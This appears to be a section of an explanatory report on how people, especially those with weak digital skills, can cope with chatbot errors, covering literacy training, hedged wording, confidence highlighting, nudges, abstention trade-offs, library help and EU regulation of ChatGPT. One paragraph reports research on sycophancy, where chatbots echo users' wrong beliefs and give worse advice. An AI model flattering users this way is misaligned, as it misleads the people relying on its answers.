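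Workshop pupils also got modestly higher marks on the problems. But which classes attended depended on the school timetable rather than random assignment. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 didn't finish it. If those who missed the test were weaker students, the workshop will look more effective than it was.

The workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources, so the results don't show whether pupils would catch an invented reference. They practised something closer to the problem of the man who forgets to tell a chatbot that he takes warfarin. Clerc and colleagues call for longer studies to find out whether the effects last.

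Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not reliably predict how they behaved, which is a reason for caution about the self-ratings in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). In that study, some of 313 American adults played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a moderate difference. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations. The study then measured whether AI could persuade people, but it did not test whether they could spot its errors.

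Training may also need to address errors that start with the user. Chatbots tend to agree with what people already believe, even when it is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports preliminary results from a task in which people ranked items and then got a language model's advice on their ranking. The worse their first ranking was, the worse the advice. Training people in AI literacy made the model less likely to copy a wrong ranking and significantly improved its advice, but their mistakes still affected its replies. The paper concludes that prompting and AI literacy alone may not be enough.

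People who know little about a subject could therefore get worse advice as well as finding it harder to judge. They can reduce the risk by asking questions that don't suggest an answer for the chatbot to agree with, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" instead of "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?"

There is little evidence on whether training helps adults with weak digital skills. Clerc and colleagues taught teenagers during school hours, and the role-playing study recruited adults through Prolific, an online research platform. Tulin's sample included many people with less education, but they watched a warning instead of taking a lesson. To benefit from a course, an older person who avoids computers would have to hear about it, get there, keep up with it, and remember what it taught months later when a wrong answer appeared.

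### Showing where a model is unsure

A warning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears more often on the wrong ones. The simplest warning is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool's answers included first-person phrases of this kind, people agreed with the tool less often and answered more accurately. The gain seems to have come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

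People respond to hedged wording, and it takes them almost no time to read. But it is difficult to get a chatbot to hedge on the answers that are doubtful, because the confidence an AI system states can be a poor guide to whether it is right, as the quiz tournaments showed. If a chatbot hedges every answer, the hedging is no more informative than a general warning, and people will reject right answers for no benefit.

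Highlighting can be more precise than a hedge because it can mark a single doubtful figure in an otherwise correct paragraph. In a second experiment on choosing cars, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured parts of the chatbot's answers according to the model's confidence. With this highlighting, people spotted substantially more of the wrong information and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures barely changed.

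Highlighting the uncertain parts of a chatbot's answer has some of the best evidence of any of these remedies, because it made people better at noticing actual errors. But it can't flag a mistake that the model makes with high confidence, and it might even make such a mistake more convincing if readers assume that unmarked text is correct. Readers also need to know what the colours mean and what to do about a doubtful figure.

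Coloured text doesn't always help, either. In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning significantly affected how often people made mistakes despite a correct AI suggestion, but inline highlighting did not. The highlights weren't meant to mark passages the AI was unsure about, so this result doesn't contradict the car experiment.

### Source links and reminders to check

Links, by contrast, let readers check an answer but don't indicate whether it is right. They helped somewhat in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, where the links were real and relevant and people had only eight questions to answer.

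In everyday use, people rarely open a chatbot's links. Shi and colleagues found that reference and academic sites received a larger share of clicks from ChatGPT than from Google, so people may have made some of these few visits to check an answer. A link next to the sentence it supports shows readers which page to open, but they still have to find and understand the relevant passage. For a slow reader, that may take longer than getting the answer did.

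Many chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the same notice appears under every answer, readers can't use it to work out which answers to doubt. It can still help if it prompts people to check well, but few have time to do that for every answer.

Nguyen and Lee (2026), in *Nudging students to fact-check GenAI outputs*, asked 300 university students in Singapore what they thought of nudges to check AI answers. A nudge is a small design change that steers people towards a choice without forcing it. The students watched a video showing two kinds. Simple nudges used emails, app alerts and reminders. More reflective ones showed students their progress, their standing in the class or goals they had set. The students then rated each nudge on a seven-point scale.

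| Average rating, out of 7 | Lower digital literacy | Higher digital literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of simple nudges | 4.84 | 5.20 |
| Acceptability of reflective nudges | 4.73 | 5.00 |
| Expected effectiveness of simple nudges | 4.97 | 5.39 |
| Expected effectiveness of reflective nudges | 4.81 | 5.19 |

Students slightly preferred the simple nudges, but they saw them in a video, not while using a chatbot. Their ratings therefore measure attitudes and don't show whether a reminder would make anyone check an answer or catch an error.

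The lower ratings from less digitally literate students fit the worry that nudges appeal most to people who need them least. Judging by the size and spread of the two groups, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, students also rated their own literacy on a seven-point scale, so those who tend to give high ratings would rate both their literacy and the nudges higher. The less literate group was also defined only as students below the median of 5.44 out of 7, and most adults with weak digital skills have much less experience than these students.

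Reminders to check an answer would be more useful if they depended on the question or the answer. A chatbot could suggest calling a pharmacist when a question involves two medicines, and leave out the reminder when someone asks for a recipe. That would give people a reason to check the answers where a mistake could do the most harm, and save them time on the rest.

### Chatbots that decline to answer

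A chatbot can also withhold an answer when the model's internal confidence is low, so the user doesn't have to notice a hedge, interpret a colour or open a page. But it will also withhold some correct answers.

The confidence scores that Steyvers and colleagues measured give a rough idea of this cost. They corresponded to a d′ of about 1. Suppose a chatbot with confidence scores this informative answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it declined whenever its confidence fell below a level that removed half of the errors, it would also withhold about 16% of the right answers:

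- 50 wrong answers withheld and 50 still given
- about 143 right answers withheld and 757 still given

The error rate among the answers the chatbot gave would fall from 10% to about 6%, but it would withhold about three right answers for every error it avoided. If it had got only 30 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same rule would withhold about ten right answers for every error avoided. Newer models may have confidence scores that better distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they would withhold fewer right answers for each error avoided.

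Whether this is worthwhile depends on the subject and on what people do next, so a single threshold for every question would make little sense. The man who takes warfarin loses little if a chatbot sends him to a pharmacist, but a Yorùbá speaker with few other sources may lose the only answer they could have got.

Developers also have a commercial reason to make chatbots answer, because people may switch to a chatbot that declines less often. In NewsGuard's audits, chatbots stopped declining news questions within a year. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored, which would weaken another incentive to guess but wouldn't remove the commercial one.

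### Help from libraries and public services

People who can't judge a chatbot's answer can ask a librarian or pharmacist instead of comparing sources themselves. A librarian may know which official page gives the rule on a benefit. A pharmacist can ask what other medicines the person takes, which may matter more than whether the chatbot's answer is true.

The case for this kind of help rests more on reasoning than on trials that count chatbot errors. But there is demand for it, since many non-users in the Italian survey said education and support might change their minds. A library could offer a short course and also let people bring a particular answer to the desk, where someone who has forgotten the course could still get help.

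Help from staff is expensive and limited. Staff can't check all ten questions a person might ask a chatbot in a day, and they aren't available at midnight. People also won't ask for help unless they suspect that an answer might be wrong or know that the subject is risky. Staff who use a chatbot may repeat its mistakes, so they need access to reliable sources.

Public services can also reduce errors before anyone asks for help, by stating at the top of official pages where and when a rule applies. This might make AI search less likely to give, for example, an English rule to a reader in Scotland, and it would also help people who read the page themselves. It would not help when a chatbot answers from its training without looking at the page.

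### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large online services. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the law, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

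According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet its extra obligations under the Act. It must assess and reduce the "systemic" risks that its service creates for society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, health, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI must undergo independent audits, publish transparency reports and give researchers access to data.

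These duties could cover some wrong answers. If ChatGPT often gave voters the wrong registration deadline, this would plausibly count as a risk to elections, and dangerous advice about medicines could count as a risk to health. OpenAI might then have to change how ChatGPT handles such questions. But the listed duties don't set a maximum error rate or require anyone to check individual answers. An answer that gives an outdated savings limit might harm the person who relies on it without counting as a systemic risk.

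It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the designation covers the search function but not the chat function, and adds that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the question is more open. They argue that the chat function could qualify as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must also assess.

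The new duties may clearly cover ChatGPT's answer to the man who takes warfarin if it searched the web, but less clearly if it answered from its training. Searching the web tends to reduce invented answers, so the duties may be weakest where such answers are more likely. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, the legal researcher Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies rules written for ordinary search engines.

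Data access may be the most useful part. Approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and whether its safeguards work. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. Researchers could study ChatGPT in a similar way to find out how often it gives wrong answers about elections or health, and whether people open the sources. They couldn't easily find out who acted on a wrong answer after closing the chat.

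### The AI Act's literacy duty

The EU's AI Act also has a provision on AI literacy, but it is aimed at organisations and their staff. The original Article 4 required companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened this duty.

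The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. Organisations don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This replaces a stricter duty, which lawmakers said didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The Commission and EU governments must help organisations meet the new duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

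The Act's definition of AI literacy is broader than this duty. It includes the skills and knowledge of "affected persons" (Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*), but Article 4 does not require anyone to teach them. A public library that runs a chatbot for visitors has to support the AI literacy of its librarians, not of the visitors. OpenAI likewise has a duty towards its staff but not, under this article, towards the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

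The duty could still help the public indirectly. A pharmacist who knows that a chatbot may invent a source is less likely to pass on its mistake. But an employer could meet a duty to "take measures" with a short online course, and the experiments by Tulin and Clerc suggest that its content matters a great deal. A course that only lists dangers might make staff more doubtful but no better at spotting errors.

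### Remedies that don't rely on skill

People with low digital literacy are least likely to benefit from remedies that depend on the user's effort. Suppose two people each get 1,000 answers from a chatbot, 100 of them wrong. One catches 40 of the errors and accepts 60, while the other, who has weaker skills, catches 10 and accepts 90.

| Wrong answers accepted | More skilled person | Less skilled person | Gap |
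|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Only the more skilled person takes a course and now catches 60% | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| The less skilled person takes a course instead and now catches 20% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors | 30 | 45 | 15 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A course that attracts mainly confident people widens the gap, even though it harms nobody. Even a course that doubles the share of errors the less skilled person catches helps them less than halving the chatbot's errors, because they were catching so few. Some of the gain from a better chatbot would disappear if people became less alert, but that loss would be small for someone who catches only one error in ten.

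Developers could also make changes that require nothing from the user, such as having the chatbot search official pages by default for questions about benefits, voting and medicines. They could make sure that a short answer keeps its most important warning, since Cahyono found that models often drop such warnings when people ask for simplicity. A less effusive tone might lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but it would probably also lead them to accept fewer right ones, without helping them tell the two apart.

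Hedges and highlighting show which part of a chatbot's answer is doubtful, but the user still has to act on the warning. Someone with weak digital skills could do that more easily if the message named a next step. "Ask your pharmacist before taking this" requires less interpretation than an amber underline or "confidence: 62%".

Users can't tell whether a developer has built remedies for errors into a chatbot, or whether those remedies work. A company could also drop one in the next version without anyone noticing. People therefore still need another way to get important answers, and those who can't check a source themselves will need a person they can ask.
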